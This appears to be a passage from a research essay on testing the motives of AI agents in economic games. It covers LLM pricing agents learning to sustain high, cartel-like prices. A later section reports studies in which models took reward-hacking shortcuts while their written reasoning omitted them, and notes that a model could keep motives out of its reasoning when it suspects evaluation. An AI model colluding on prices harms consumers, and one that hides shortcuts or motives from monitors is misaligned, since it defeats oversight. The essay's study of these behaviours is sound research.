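The agent trained against the copying rival was deterred from cutting its price because that rival had copied its cuts during training. It had never met a rival that cut first, and it did not respond to one that did. The agent trained against the cheating rival copied its rival's last price. When Tran and Yu put one agent of each kind in the same market, the audit correctly identified the second as the enforcer.

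The enforcement was fragile. Of the nine runs against the cheating rival, seven produced pairs that kept prices high. In three of those seven, the copies took turns making the cut, and the firm that cut first came out ahead. Enforcement succeeded in the other four, twice only narrowly. With nine runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from 14 to 79 percent. In the first run, cuts of 2 and 5 percent were profitable even though the rival matched them, while a cut of 20 percent lost heavily.

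The agent also didn't give up profit to punish its rival. When the rival charges $1.80, a firm earns 23.7 cents by staying at $2 and 32.7 by matching. If the rival has already gone back to $2, charging $1.80 earns 42.1 cents instead of 33.3. The agent learned to match because matching is immediately profitable. In the audit, "punishment" means any response that makes a price cut unprofitable, so it includes many responses that aren't costly punishment.

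### The price war that agents rarely tried

A price war is the counterpart of fighting in the entry game. Waging one gave up 27 percent of a period's competitive profit and could raise profit only by preventing cheating. Keeping the monopoly price and answering each cheat with a war would have earned 5 percent more than the best alternative. No language model learned this strategy unaided. In each of the nine runs, the agent tried a war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to cheating, so training had almost no examples to reinforce.

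Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the agent's answers with a war and trained the agent as if it had chosen the war itself. In all four such runs, the agent learned to wage wars, choosing them in 30 to 58 percent of its own answers. When they forced the wars but left them out of the training update, the agent did not learn to wage them. An agent that doesn't use costly punishment may therefore care about the future but never have discovered that punishing benefits it.

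Q-learning is an older method that makes such discoveries more likely. A Q-learner keeps a table of estimated values for every action in every situation, and it tries actions at random early in training. Against the same cheating rival, 49 of 50 Q-learners came to wage the war in at least a tenth of their answers, but they needed about 30 times as much experience as the language models. With an amount of experience closer to the language models', only one of 50 waged it at all, in at most 6 percent of its answers. In the ordinary pricing game, where two Q-learners train against each other, they answered a forced price cut with one 1.3 times as large, and the forced cut lost money.

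### What the myopic twins show

The myopic twin of the agent trained against the cheating rival settled at about the competitive price and barely responded to price cuts at that level. To compare the agents in the same situation, Tran and Yu held both firms at $2 for eight periods and then forced a 10 percent cut. The forward-looking agents scored 1.00 and the twin scored 0.11. Forcing price wars into a myopic twin's training had no effect.

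These results suggest that the response depends on a concern for the future, but the twin also had a different experience in training. It undercut its rival from early on, and the rival responded by charging the competitive price and almost never cheated. The twin therefore rarely encountered the cheating that taught the other agent to match price cuts. Two myopic twins built from another small model, Llama-3.2-1B, did copy cuts in some situations, scoring 0.59 and 0.44. A cleaner ablation would show both agents the same scripted cheating and change only the credit for future rewards.

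An instruction avoids this problem because it does not change the agent's training. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that Tran and Yu prompted but did not train, scored 1.01 after a 10 percent price cut, compared with 0.37 for a firm maximizing current profit. When instructed that only current profit counted, it scored 0.45, close to that firm's score, and its response lasted one period. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions without the instruction, and it priced at the competitive level with it, so the two versions again mostly faced different situations.

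Both of the audit's markets are highly simplified, and the trained models had at most 4 billion parameters. The forced cuts lasted one period, so the audit would miss an agent that punishes only persistent cheating. The method also requires a market that the experimenter can copy, so testing an agent already at work in a real market means building a replica. The learned enforcement depended partly on familiar numbers. When prices were multiplied by ten, two of the seven high-price pairs fell to the competitive level or below.

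### An older dispute about pricing algorithms

Economists were already debating what a response to a forced deviation proves. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that Q-learners keep prices high by learning to punish price cuts. Fish and colleagues describe this punishment as fading over several periods. Schildknecht (*Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, 2026) repeated the experiment and confirmed that the algorithms enter a price war before returning to their usual price.

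Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that the algorithms also start a price war after a rival raises its price. Some settle on outcomes worse than competition and penalize departures from those. In separate theoretical work, Lambin argues that high prices come from algorithms learning at the same time and that the apparent punishment is spurious. Calvano and colleagues had put the question in the title of a 2023 paper, *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?*

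A simple rule can produce what looks like a punishment scheme. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion (2025)* reports that the most successful Q-learners in a simplified market learn "win-stay, lose-shift", which means repeating a move that went well and changing one that went badly. Suppose two such players are cooperating and an experimenter forces one to defect. The defector does well and defects again, while its victim does badly and switches to defecting. Both now do badly, so both switch back to cooperating. The victim's moves look like punishment followed by forgiveness, but they involve no plan to influence the other player.

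When Tran and Yu forced a price rise, their Q-learners cut prices about as sharply as they did after a forced price cut. A rise sends customers to the rival, so the rival has no injury to retaliate for and no undercutting to deter. The Q-learners respond to any departure from the usual pattern. This response still makes price cuts unprofitable, so it can keep prices high. The myopic Q-learners showed no clear response to either change, which is some evidence against the view that the price wars are purely an accident of learning.

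The experimenter can run a similar check in the entry game by forcing the entrant to do something unexpected but harmless, such as giving the defender a point, instead of forcing it to enter. A defender that fights the next entrant after any surprise is neither retaliating nor building a reputation.

### When a habit outlives its reason

The hardest case for these tests is a defender that was trained against entrants who always saw its earlier fights. It learned to fight because fighting kept later entrants out, and it still fights when an experimenter gives it one last entrant and hides the fight from everyone else.

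The defender learned to fight because fighting built a reputation during training, but it is no longer building one, because its behavior no longer depends on whether later entrants will find out. The behavior may not be spite either. In the impunity version of the entry game, where fighting does not lower the entrant's payoff, a spiteful defender accommodates, while a defender with a habit of fighting every entry may still fight. Such a habit resembles a commitment to a crude rule, except that training set the rule and nobody announced it.

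Tran and Yu's forced wars left habits of this kind. In training, the wars had deterred a cheater that used to start its cuts from the monopoly price. When paired with its own copy, the agent from the first run still started a war after a 20 percent cut from that price, but it only matched a 20 percent cut from $2. The agent from the third run started a war if the cut came in period 3 but not if it came in period 51. An experimenter using the horizon test might interpret this as reputation-building, since the agent fights early and not late. A simpler explanation is that training games lasted 16 periods, so the agent had never seen a period numbered 51.

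People may have similar habits. Jordan and Rand (2019), in *Signaling when no one is watching*, propose that people rely on a rule of thumb that their reputation is usually at stake. Checking whether anyone is watching takes effort, and people who seem calculating about morality can lose respect. People may therefore do better not to check, even if this sometimes leads to pointless punishment.

Jordan and Rand varied how much observers could have learned about a subject from seeing them punish, had anyone been watching. Subjects could pay 5 cents to take 15 cents from someone who had refused to share money with a third person. Some subjects could also share money themselves. Sharing is a clearer sign of trustworthiness than punishing, so being able to share lowers the reputational value of punishment. Although nobody's reputation was at stake, 32 percent of subjects punished when they had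 no chance to share, compared with 27 percent when they did (6,076 subjects in four experiments). In the largest experiment, the difference remained after Jordan and Rand excluded everyone who wrongly thought that other players could affect their pay.

The difference was larger among less deliberative people, such as those who did worse on arithmetic problems with tempting wrong answers. When reputation was at stake, deliberativeness made no such difference. Both results fit a rule of thumb that more deliberative people override when it doesn't apply. But the effect is only 5 percentage points, and the experiments don't show how much of the remaining 27 percent comes from the same rule of thumb. Another explanation is that people who have just declined to share feel hypocritical about punishing others for it. In a follow-up experiment, the effect on punishment among people who shared was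 too small to distinguish from chance.

*How Reputation Does (and Does Not) Drive People to Punish Without Looking* (Jordan and Kteily, 2023) found that reputation leads people to punish without considering opposing views only because it makes them punish more in general. Observers preferred punishers who had looked at the other side first, so punishing without looking need not be a strategy for impressing people.

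An experimenter can apply Jordan and Rand's design to AI agents by keeping every fight hidden and varying something that made fighting worthwhile in training, such as the number of entrants still to come. A spiteful defender with σ = 0.4 fights a hidden last entrant as readily as a hidden first one. A defender with a reputational habit may fight the hidden first entrant but spare the hidden last, because fighting the last one never benefited it in training. A defender with a cruder habit would fight both, so the impunity version would then be the better test.

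### What retraining can settle

No experiment described here trains an agent to build a reputation and then hides its fights. The most direct way to do this would be to train many defenders from the same starting model, half against entrants who see the defender's record and half against entrants who don't, and then test all of them with their records hidden. If only the first half fight in the test, the visible record in training caused the fighting. The experimenter would still have to vary the payoffs to find out whether it did so by producing spite or a habit.

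Such a comparison needs many runs, because identical training can produce different agents. In five of Tran and Yu's nine runs against the cheating rival, the agents enforced nothing. If an ablation had no effect, there would still be about a 1 in 19 chance that five retrained agents would all fail to enforce.

Another option is to continue training the defender with its fights hidden. A habit of fighting can survive this training, even though each fight now loses 2 points and gains nothing. The method that Tran and Yu mainly used compares several attempts at the same situation and shifts the agent toward those that earned more. If the defender fights in every attempt, there is no difference to learn from. When they trained one of their enforcing agents against itself for another 50 rounds, every attempt was the same, so it could learn nothing from the rewards. Its response to a cut weakened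 anyway, and a 10 percent cut went from losing money to gaining a little.

The experimenter could get around this by forcing some accommodations and giving the agent credit for them, as with the forced wars. The fighting should then stop, but this would not show that it had been a habit, since training on the defender's own points would discourage spiteful fights just as much. Making the fights visible again afterwards is more informative. If the defender resumes fighting immediately, with no further training, it can tell when a reputation is worth having. If it has to learn to fight again, it probably had only the habit.

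Retraining can't show why the original defender fought when unseen. It may never have considered whether anyone would find out, or it may have doubted the promise of secrecy. Even a small doubt can justify fighting. If one visible fight would keep out all ten remaining entrants, the defender loses 2 points now by fighting but gains 30 if the fight is leaked, so a selfish defender should fight if it thinks the chance of a leak is above 1 in 15. The experimenter can test this on a copy of the original by announcing different chances of a leak and then leaking fights at those rates. A defender that fights because it doubts the secrecy should stop once the announced chance is low enough, while one that never considers leaks should fight at every level. A defender that doesn't believe the announced chances would also fight at every level, so this test can't distinguish it from one that never considers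 leaks.

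## What agents' stated reasons can and cannot show

Asking a defender why it fought takes far less work than retraining it or copying a whole market. A language model will nearly always answer, and it may also have written out its reasoning before it acted. But an experimenter has to check both the answer and the reasoning against behavior before treating them as evidence of a motive.

### Reasoning, explanations and answers

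Reasoning that an agent writes before it acts can help cause the action. A language model computes each new word from the words before it, so if a defender writes "the next entrant is watching" and then chooses to fight, that sentence was one of the inputs to its choice. To test whether the sentence mattered, an experimenter can stop a copy of the defender just before it chooses, delete the sentence and let the copy continue. If the copy still fights, the sentence probably made no difference. Deleting the sentence is safer than rewriting it, because a new sentence could give the defender a reason it would never have had.

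An explanation given after an act can't have caused it, so its value depends on whether it predicts what the agent will do in new conditions. Suppose a defender says it fought because the entrant would otherwise have finished 4 points ahead. If that is true, the defender should accommodate in the poorer-entrant version, where accommodation leaves both sides with 2. The experimenter can also give the record of play to a model that took no part and ask why the defender fought. If that model gives the same explanation, the defender's may be only a guess from the record.

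Some questions ask about an agent's preferences without referring to a particular act, such as whether it would rather get 5 points and have someone else get 5, or get 6 and have the other get 2. The answers are evidence of a motive if they predict the agent's choices in games that the questions didn't describe. If the answers reflect a motive, an instruction or further training that changes them should also change those choices.

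### What the pricing agents wrote

Tran and Yu forced price cuts in copies of a running market, so they could compare what their agents wrote with how the agents reacted to the cuts. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses, and open-weight agents did so in up to 16 percent, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. The table covers four of the prompted agents. In the last column, a full match again scores 1, and a firm that maximizes only current profit scores roughly 0.3 to 0.4.

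| Agent | Responses that mention a price war or retaliation | The same, when told that only current profit counts | Response to a forced price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46 percent | 2 percent | 1.04 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 15 to 16 percent | 9 to 12 percent | 0.25 to 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 9 percent | 7 percent | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 percent | 0 percent | 0.51 |

Qwen3-8B wrote about price wars almost as often when the future didn't count as when it did, so these mentions are weak evidence of whether it was trying to influence its rival. Qwen3-32B never mentioned a price war, though it responded more strongly than a short-sighted firm would. But it scored 0.48 when told to ignore the future, so its response wasn't an attempt at deterrence.

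The percentages come from searching the agents' notes and visible reasoning for "price war" and "retaliat". The search counts "answer any cut with a price war" and "avoid a price war" equally, and Tran and Yu describe the result as a measure of stated fear of retaliation. If an agent fears a price war and never starts one, its behavior is consistent with its notes, and it would be a mistake to read those notes as a threat.

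Tran and Yu coded the text more carefully in their other game, where agents trade an asset. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, answered six yes-or-no questions about each of 150 responses from most runs, including whether the trader considered punishing another trader. Two stronger models then labeled 200 of these responses, and two people labeled 100. The first model flagged every case of punishment that either person found, but about a quarter of the cases it flagged were false alarms. It identified only 37 percent of the cases where the people found a trader trying to work out a rival's strategy. Tran and Yu did not check the pricing percentages against other models or people in this way.

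Even an obvious keyword such as "punish" has to be read in context. In 382,700 notes and reasoning traces from traders with no instruction to punish, the word appeared 48 times and always referred to the market, as when a trader noted that the price had punished its large orders. The absence of any mention of punishment is also weak evidence that a trader does not intend to punish, since Qwen3-8B traders instructed to punish wrote about it in only 38 percent of the responses that the first model read.

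The most informative test used a plan that GPT-5.2 wrote for itself in a high-price session. The plan was to match any price cut, and the agent did so in full. Tran and Yu then rebuilt the session with the same prices, history and plan, but changed the objective to current profit only. The agent's average response fell to 0.40, about what a short-sighted firm would do. The plan correctly described the agent's behavior under its original objective, but the agent didn't stick to it when future profit no longer counted. This is evidence against commitment to a written policy, although it comes from four forced cuts in a session that Tran and Yu chose for its high prices.

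### When the reasoning leaves out the cause

Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning reveals what drove its answer only if they already know the cause. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues introduced a known cause by adding hints to questions, such as a remark that an expert favored a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was added, the hint had influenced its choice. The share of these cases in which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint was often below 20 percent.

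In the entry game, the hint could be a sentence telling the defender that later entrants will see its choice. If adding this sentence makes the defender fight instead of accommodate, but its stated reasoning mentions only fairness, that reasoning leaves out a cause of the choice.

Those models date from early 2025, and later results show that training can make such omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent during training, while words about shortcuts fell by 61 percent. The share of shortcuts that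 the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. A developer who penalized spiteful reasoning could make the same mistake and end up with an agent that fights as often as before but sounds less spiteful in its reasoning.

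Reasoning can become misleading even when nobody penalizes particular thoughts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which open models learned to take shortcuts. When training included a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model's output, the models took the shortcut while writing as if they were solving the problem. This is probably because the reward for the shortcut outweighed the penalty, whereas unusual reasoning was penalized and brought no extra reward.

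Models also differ in how well they can control their reasoning when asked to. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro still shows more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet. A model with this ability could keep a motive out of its reasoning if it had a reason to, such as suspecting the experimenter was evaluating it. An experimenter who wants to rely on written reasoning should therefore find out whether training rewarded or penalized the reasoning itself as well as the final choice.

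### Preferences in answers and in games

Preference questions avoid some of these problems because the experimenter can fit a formula to many answers instead of interpreting one explanation. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested whether the fitted preferences carry over to games. They gave three open models 15 sets of choices between fixed outcomes. The models also played three games about contributing to a common good, preventing a shared loss and using a limited resource, each with a scripted partner.

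In the direct choices, all three models valued the partner's payoff about as much as their own. A model with those weights would give up 4 points to give the partner 5. In the games, the weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero, so the same model would give up almost nothing for that gain. Abels and colleagues also included environmental effects as a possible concern, and these too mattered less in the games. In the final round, with no later rounds to plan for, every model earned more for itself in every game than its direct choices predicted.

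The formula that Abels and colleagues fitted allows for mistakes, repetition and failure to plan ahead, so bad play alone doesn't explain the gap. Formulas fitted to one game also kept some of their predictive power in the others. An agent's choices in another game are therefore probably a better guide to how it will play the entry game than its answers to a questionnaire. Cook and colleagues' estimates of inequity aversion also call for caution, because they come from one-shot divisions of a pot that resemble the direct choices.

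Instructions about what to value shifted both kinds of choice, but unevenly. When the models were told to care only about the environment, full compliance would have meant giving it a weight of 1. The average weight was 0.88 in the common-good game and 0.99 in the shared-loss game, but only 0.42 in the resource game.

None of these games had a punishment option, although a player in the resource game could overuse the resource, giving up some of its own earnings to lower the partner's. Even in that game, the formula couldn't have represented general spite, because the weight on the partner's payoff can't fall below zero. A separate term can represent a preference for a larger gap between the payoffs, but that preference would favor gains for the partner whenever the partner was already ahead. The experiment therefore shows that preferences may not carry over from answers to games, but not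 whether an agent's answers would predict spite.

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found better agreement when the behavior closely resembled the question. Five frontier models compared every pair from a list of 72 entities a user might donate to and chose the one they preferred. In separate conversations, they advised a user which of two entities to support. The rankings based on their choices and on their advice had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. The models were also more likely to refuse to give advice when the pair included an entity they liked less.

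The models' behavior matched their stated preferences less closely as the tasks became less like the question about those preferences. When correct answers in a reading test would earn money for an entity, two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one showed the opposite tendency, and two showed no clear relationship. On longer agentic tasks, preferences made no detectable difference. Slama and colleagues had also told the models that the donation choice was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to apply their own preferences to it.

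A questionnaire about punishment might fail in the same way. A model could consistently answer that it would never pay to hurt an entrant, and advise others against it, but still fight one when it runs a market itself.

### Does reported anger cause punishment?

*Outraged AI* examined another kind of statement, agents' ratings of their own emotions. Before deciding whether to punish someone for an unfair division, each agent rated how positive or negative it felt and how strongly. Lower ratings went with more punishment. Among unfair divisions, with the price of punishing held constant, the correlation was −0.73 for o3-mini and −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with −0.19 for people.

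These correlations don't show that the emotion caused the punishment. Each agent had instructions to act as a particular human participant, whose description included scores for sensitivity to injustice and emotional reactivity. An agent playing someone easily outraged would likely report anger and also punish, even if its emotion rating had no effect on its choice. A statistical analysis of whether unfairness affects punishment through emotion has the same weakness, because the experimenters didn't assign the emotions at random.

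In the second experiment, the same agents played with and without a request to rate their emotions. The request roughly doubled the odds that people and o3-mini would punish, and multiplied those odds by about 5 for DeepSeek-R1 and 11 for DeepSeek-V3. This is good evidence that asking about emotions makes these models punish more, but it doesn't show that an emotion-like state drives their punishment when nobody asks.

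Asking the model to rate its feelings brought up emotion, added a step before the decision and left a number in the text that the model read when it chose. Any of these could have raised punishment. *Outraged AI* partly controlled for this in people by having another group solve arithmetic problems on the same kind of grid, which didn't increase punishment. It reports no such comparison for the models. A stronger test would change only the written rating. After a model has rated its feelings at −60, the experimenter could change the number to +20 in a copy of the text and have the model choose from each version. If it punishes less with the altered copy, the written rating affects the choice.

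Asking an agent about its motives may change what it does next, so the experimenter should ask a separate copy of the agent or wait until the game is over.

### Why a fairness reason is so common

A language model learns to write from human text, in which people who punish others usually say they did it for justice. Few write that they gave up money because they enjoyed someone else's loss. Further training on human judgments probably strengthens this tendency, since people are likely to prefer answers that appeal to fairness. An agent that punishes is therefore likely to cite fairness whatever its motive.

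Suppose 100 defenders have fought, half of them inequity-averse and half spiteful, and that 90 percent of the inequity-averse ones and 75 percent of the spiteful ones say they did it for fairness. Among the defenders that give this reason, 55 percent are inequity-averse, barely more than the 50 percent we started with. A rarer statement could tell us more. If 10 percent of the spiteful defenders and 1 percent of the others write that they wanted the entrant to lose, 91 percent of those who write it are spiteful. (These percentages are invented. An experimenter could estimate real ones with positive controls.)

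In *Outraged AI*, people's explanations leaned toward words about fairness, while DeepSeek-R1's reasoning leaned toward words about emotion. The difference was small, and R1 may have used emotion words because it was asked to rate emotions.

Slama and colleagues found a clearer case of stated reasons varying with an unstated preference. When three of the tested models refused to give donation advice about the entities they liked least, they cited a need to stay neutral in 27 to 30 percent of refusals. For the entities they liked most, they cited neutrality in 1 to 2 percent of refusals and nearly always said that the choice was a personal one for the user. A duty to stay neutral should apply equally to every entity. Slama and colleagues could detect the pattern only by comparing many refusals with preferences they had measured separately.

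### The case for reading the text anyway

Written reasons still give some information about an agent's behavior. In the pricing audit, the agent that wrote most about price wars was also the only one that retaliated. When its objective no longer included the future, both its writing about price wars and its retaliation nearly disappeared. This is only one agent, and it also charged much lower prices under the new objective, so it had less to defend. Even at the end of Google's accidental training run, the model mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts. A reader would have missed many individual cases but would have known that the model was taking shortcuts.

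Reasoning can also suggest a test that nobody had planned. One of GPT-5.2's plans was to match the rival's price exactly if it fell below $2.55, and to return to $2.56 once the rival had stayed at $2.55 or more for two rounds. An experimenter could make the rival cut its price once to $2.54 and once to $2.55, and see whether the agent responds differently. The keyword search would have missed that passage because it contains neither "price war" nor "retaliat".

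An unexpected reason can be just as useful. If a defender writes that it must fight because the prompt calls the entrant a rival, the experimenter can replace "rival" with a neutral word.

### Turning a reason into a prediction

Each reason a defender gives for fighting implies a condition in which it should stop.

| The defender writes that it fought because | It should accommodate when |
|---|---|
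| later entrants would stay away | it knows that no later entrant will learn of the fight |
| the entrant would have finished ahead | accommodation leaves both sides with the same payoff |
| the entrant chose to invade its market | a coin toss decides that the entrant comes in |
| it had threatened to fight | it had no chance to send a threat |
| it wanted the entrant to lose | fighting no longer takes anything from the entrant |

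If an agent's stated reason is "It was unfair", that is too vague to test, because it could refer to the payoff gap or to the entrant's choice. Those belong in different rows, so the experimenter should derive a prediction from each meaning and test both.

The experimenter should write down the predictions before running the test and use new copies of the defender that can't see the earlier explanation, since a copy that sees it might act consistently with it for that reason alone. If the defender keeps fighting when its stated reason no longer applies, that reason wasn't necessary for the fight, though it may still have contributed. If the defender stops, the reason has passed one test, but another motive could produce the same behavior. For example, a defender that stops fighting when the fight is hidden may only want to look tough, so the next test should use onlookers who will never play.

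## Combining the tests in one experiment

An experimenter can narrow down a defender's motive by running several tests on the same defender, changing one condition at a time, and comparing the pattern of results with what each motive predicts.

### What each motive predicts

In the starting condition, any of the motives could lead the defender to fight. The game has its base payoffs, and many entrants are still to come and will learn what happens. The defender can tell which entrants have entered before, and it has privately threatened to fight the current one. Each column below changes one of these features. Each cell shows how the rate of fighting should change if the defender has only that row's motive.

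| Motive | Later entrants won't learn of the fight | No entrants are left | Defender can't recognize entrants | Accommodation leaves both sides with 2 | Defender had no chance to threaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation-building | Falls | Falls | Same | Same | Same |
| Inequity aversion | Same | Same | Same | Falls | Same |
| Spite | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Commitment to its word | Same | Same | Same | Same | Falls |
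| Retaliation for repeated entry | Same | Same | Falls | Same | Same or falls |
| Habit of fighting | Same | Same or falls | Same | Same | Same |

Two cells are uncertain, because an ignored warning may provoke a retaliator and a habit may not extend to the last entrant.

Even combined, the five manipulations can't distinguish spite from a habit of fighting every entrant. They also can't distinguish either of these from a rule to fight every entrant, or from retaliation for the current entry alone, unless ignored warnings provoke more retaliation. Because spite doesn't predict that any of the manipulations will reduce fighting, an experimenter using only these five could infer spite only by ruling out the other explanations, and could never rule out habit.

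Three controls from earlier sections fill this gap. When the fight is hidden, a spiteful defender stops fighting if fighting doesn't reduce the entrant's payoff, while a defender that fights out of habit may continue. A retaliator stops fighting when a coin toss, rather than the entrant, decides whether the entrant enters. Only a spiteful defender gives up some of its own payoff to harm an entrant that stayed out.

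No cell in the table predicts a rise in fighting. If a defender fights more when nobody will find out, it may have been trying to look peaceful, and that motive would need its own row.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent fights in 60 percent of public encounters and 45 percent of private ones. The experimenter then keeps the encounters private and switches to the poorer-entrant version, where accommodation leaves both sides with 2. The agent still fights 45 percent of the time.

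Fifteen percentage points of the public fighting therefore depend on later entrants finding out about it. Reputation-building is the obvious explanation, but the agent may also want to look tough. Inequity aversion doesn't explain the other 45 percent, because removing the payoff gap changed nothing.

The remaining 45 percent isn't necessarily spite, because commitment, retaliation and habit also predict no change in either comparison, or the agent may doubt that its fights are private. Cross and colleagues drew too strong a conclusion from a similar remainder among their GPT-4o agents.

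Suppose the agent fights in 20 percent of private encounters when a coin toss decides the entry, and pays to harm 5 percent of entrants that stayed out. Then 25 of the 45 points depend on the entrant's choice, which suggests retaliation. About 5 points look like general spite, and the other 15 could come from a rule, a habit or the agent's earlier threat.

### How many encounters the comparison needs

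To compare two rates, p₁ and p₂, the experimenter needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent encounters in each condition. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For 60 and 45 percent, n is about 170. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

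The experimenter may also want to test whether publicity matters less once the payoff gap is gone. This is an interaction, a difference between two differences, so its estimate combines the sampling errors of four rates instead of two. Detecting a public–private gap that shrinks from 15 percentage points to zero takes about 340 encounters in each of the four cells, or 1,360 in total.

Kaplan (2026) argues in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that a study reporting no change should state how large a change it could have missed. In the invented example, with 170 encounters in each payoff version, the 95 percent margin of error around "no change" is about 11 percentage points either way, so inequity aversion could still account for almost a quarter of the private fights. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 760 encounters in each version.

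### What counts as one encounter

These calculations assume independent encounters, which 170 answers to the same prompt are not. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) allows that repeated answers from fresh conversations may be independent draws from a model's responses to that one prompt. They can show precisely how often the agent responds a given way to that prompt, but its wording can affect them all. If the word "rival" makes the agent fight, it can do so in all 170. Treating such answers as separate participants is called pseudoreplication, and Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends basing the sample size on the number of independent units.

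The loss of information depends on how similar the answers to one prompt are. With m answers per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the experimenter divides the number of answers by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

For example, *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured flattery in Google's Gemini models using 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, about 25 per prompt. Responses to the same prompt were correlated (ρ = 0.171), so the sample was equivalent to only about 1,716 independent responses (a divisor of about 5.15). The published margins of error were therefore too narrow by a factor of about 2.3.

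With the same correlation in the entry game, 17 wordings sampled ten times each would provide as much information as 67 independent encounters, not 170. Reaching 170 would take 44 wordings. More samples per wording soon stop helping, because no wording can provide more information than 1/0.171, or about six, independent encounters. The experimenter can save some effort by using every wording in both the public and the private condition and comparing the two rates within each wording, which cancels any effect the wording has on both rates.

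Rewordings of one story may still be too similar to count as independent tests. Kaplan writes six paraphrases of each question but treats the question, not the paraphrase, as the independent unit. By that standard, 44 versions of a story about a baker are one unit, and a claim about entry games in general needs other stories. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* tested the same costly sanction under the names "deduction", "fee", "points" and "punishment". Testing four names can show that a model reacts to a word, but they are a small sample of the ways to describe a sanction.

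If one defender meets ten entrants in a single conversation, the ten decisions share a history, so the whole game counts as one observation. For a claim about what a training method produces, each training run counts as one observation. Tran and Yu's nine runs against the cheating rival therefore give nine observations, however many price cuts the experimenters forced in each.

### Checking the tests on agents with known motives

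Before testing an agent whose motive is unknown, the experimenter should run the whole experiment on positive controls. The simplest are short programs, one for each row of the table, such as a defender with σ = 0.4 or one that maximizes its total payoff. If the analysis can't recover these programs' motives, it won't recover an unknown agent's either. The experimenter can also instruct copies of the language model to have each motive, which checks that the model understands the game and notices the changes. The instruction should describe what the agent values, for example that each point the entrant loses is worth 0.4 points to the agent, because an instruction to fight when nobody is watching would only show that the model follows orders.

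Such checks can expose a bad test. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do what they believe is rewarded by the grader, the program that scores them in training. As controls, they trained three models to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. They then trained these models on invented documents about which coding style some party preferred.

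In the first version of the test, the documents described one party's preference. The models changed their style by about the same amount whichever party the documents named, so the test couldn't identify whom a model was trying to please. A model trained to please the leadership read that European law favored a style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. In the second version, the documents gave two parties opposite preferences, and the experimenters compared the results with those from documents that swapped the preferences. On short programming tasks, this version identified the right party for all three models. A test of the entry game could fail in the same way as the first version if a defender took "later entrants will see this" to mean that its developers were watching too.

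Sometimes the control fails. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) checked its measurements with scenarios that stated a motive outright. The experimenters excluded one scenario from this check because it produced no numerical rating in any of 600 prompts. When the stated motive was competitive, a tool that read the model's internal states detected it clearly, but in some conditions the model's own ratings were only about half as high as expected. An experimenter who relied on ratings alone might likewise underestimate spite.

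Kaplan adds two checks. Two samples of the same agent under identical conditions should differ only by chance, and the measured level of a trait should rise steadily with the known dose given to the agents. Kaplan varied the dose by training small models on medical advice, of which 0 to 100 percent was harmful. In the entry game, the experimenter could mix defenders instructed to act spitefully into a group at 10, 25 and 50 percent and see whether the estimate of spite rises to match.

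One of Kaplan's models could reason before answering. When it did, its behavior looked like that of a model trained only on correct advice until more than three quarters of the training advice was harmful, but without reasoning its behavior shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. The experimenter should test a defender both ways if reasoning can be switched on and off.

### A market that crossed preferences with reputation

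*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) combined instructed preferences with a change in reputation. Its market resembles car repair, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. In each market, copies of GPT-5.1 played four experts and four consumers for 16 rounds. A consumer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and earned 10 minus the price if an expert solved it, or 1.6 by staying out of the market. The expensive treatment cost the expert 6 and solved either problem. The cheap one cost 2 and solved only the small problem, so an expert could cheat by using it on a big one.

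Erlei and Meub gave the experts either no objective or one of three instructions: maximize their own payoff, care only about fairness between themselves and the consumer, or maximize the two players' total payoff. In the reputation condition, each expert kept a numbered label, so consumers could recognize one that had cheated them. In the other condition, the experts had no numbers and their labels changed places every round. Erlei and Meub ran 15 markets for each combination. The table shows the share of big problems that got the cheap treatment when experts could also overcharge. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with nearly the same rules.

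| Experts' objective | Without reputation | With reputation |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | 99.8 percent | 86.7 percent |
| Own payoff | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Fairness | 1.7 percent | 4.6 percent |
| Total payoff | 6.4 percent | 3.4 percent |
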